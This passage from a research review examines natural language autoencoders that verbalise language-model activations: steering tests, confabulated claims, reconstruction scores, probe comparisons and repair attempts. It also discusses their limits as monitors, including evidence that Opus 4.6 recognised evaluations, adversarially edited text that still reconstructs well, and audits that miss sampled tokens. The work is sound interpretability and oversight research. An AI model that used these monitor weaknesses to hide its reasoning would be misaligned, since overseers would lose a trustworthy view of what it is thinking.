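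A second experiment makes it less likely that steering only promotes a word. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 usually gave one even though the user had asked for an odd number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text captures a belief that influences the choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, that the added vector works like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The behaviour was sensitive to small details, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

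The weaker reading is hard to dismiss because the reconstructor can turn any sentence into a vector, even one that is false of the activation. A useful control would be to edit a claim in the verbaliser's output that had no basis in the activation. If that edit steered the model just as well, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn text into effective steering vectors, but not that the verbaliser had described the model correctly.

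Huang and colleagues do not run a comparable test. They inject concepts into Llama's activations, and their decoder identifies these more often than Llama does, but this tests whether the decoder detects a change, not whether the concepts it lists drive Llama's behaviour. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it typically cited the user's safety, while the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. To support the decoder's explanation, they report that a concept related to legal contexts was highly active in 48 of the 50 cases. However, the description of that concept also includes the full stop, so it may be active on many sentences unrelated to law. A better test would be to suppress the concept and check whether Llama still refuses.

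They have firmer support for a claim about arithmetic. Llama often judges 9.11 to be greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentions dates in about 30% of such cases. Meng and colleagues had earlier found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. That is the right kind of intervention, but it acted on neurons rather than on the decoder's concepts.

### Good reconstruction from false text

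An NLA's text can be false and still reconstruct the activation well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

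*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing each to a false alternative. The reconstructions were good overall, scoring 0.84 where chance is 0, but only about 2% of the changes lowered the score noticeably. The 2% figure understates the true dependence, since a similar check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the text barely affected the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the text's gist.

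*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) also tests the released Qwen NLA. In all 320 comparisons, the text for an activation reconstructed it better than a text for another activation did. The original text beat a version with one altered claim only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with chance given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. This second test also assumes that the original text was true, which is doubtful because NLAs invent so many details. If the claim was already false before it was altered, there is no reason to expect the original to reconstruct the activation better. The result may therefore reflect false text, an insensitive reconstructor, or both, and either would be a problem for someone who needs to know whether a particular claim is right.

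The warm start has a lasting effect on truthfulness. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, an NLA that started from deliberately false summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from ordinary summaries. A language model judged 0.7% of the first NLA's claims to be true, and 7.6% of the second's. The second had started at 21%, so reinforcement learning made its text less true. The experiments used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and the NLAs' text was much less accurate than that of Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6. But the result shows that an NLA can reach a good FVE even when very few of its claims are true. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and an NLA trained only on the part of each summary about that word reached an FVE of 0.67.

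When every summary ended with a demand to destroy Carthage, training removed the demand within 100 steps, presumably because it used tokens without helping the reconstructor. Training for reconstruction therefore discourages text that is the same for every input, but not false text that varies with the input.

Anthropic advises reading the explanations for themes and confirming findings by other methods. Readers can easily catch invented details about the input by checking the transcript, but they have no such record for claims about the model's reasoning. For instance, the NLA's text suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower such rates in the evaluations tested. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts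 would behave the same way.

### Reasoning by the verbaliser and the reconstructor

Both halves of an NLA are language models, so either can add conclusions of its own. Suppose the studied model has read "17 × 24 =" but hasn't yet worked out the product. A verbaliser that recognises the expression could do the multiplication itself and write that the model is thinking of 408. Conversely, the activation may contain 408 while the text mentions only "17 × 24". The reconstructor could then work out the product itself, so the reconstruction would be good even though the text left out the result.

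Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, raises the first possibility in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. In experiments on Qwen3-8B, 128-token descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but they often got the details wrong. For example, a story in which Alice gives away apples was described as one in which Sarah gives away marbles. Chalnev argues that the training rewards guesses about the surrounding text because similar text puts the reconstructor into a similar state.

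Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activation directly. A language model answered the same questions from the descriptions. The table gives accuracy in percent at the last token.

| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0 | 61.3 |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2 | 91.5 |
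| Past tense or not | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Language of the text | 99.5 | 50.7 |

Training on text in several languages raised the last figure to 78.5%. In a separate arithmetic test, the descriptions never included the exact answer for any of 50 problems with two-digit answers, although a probe could read the first digit from the activation every time. The descriptions therefore left out information that the activation contained. The worry that the verbaliser adds its own reasoning is sound in principle, but these results don't demonstrate it.

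### Attempts at repair

One way to reduce confabulation is to reward truth directly. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a preliminary report on a single Qwen model, adds a reward for names that occur in the input. It reports fewer false names and no loss of reconstruction quality. The check requires an exact match, so it can't assess claims about the model's intentions.

Dingeto changes the studied model instead. During training, linear classifiers predict chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the model to keep those facts easy to read. In small synthetic models, fresh verbalisers then stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes seen in all five standard runs were gone. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, a verbaliser conveyed the facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, but an independent probe could detect the false claims.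 Even when an adversary edited the text to make false claims and still get a good reconstruction score, the probe separated true claims from false ones with a score of 0.95 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.51 for the ordinary model.

The remaining obstacle is that an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains. Anthropic considers this too much computation for every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. An auditor therefore has to choose which activations to translate, and can miss the one that mattered. In a test where Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, the NLA detected this suspicion less often than a reader of the transcript did, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand.
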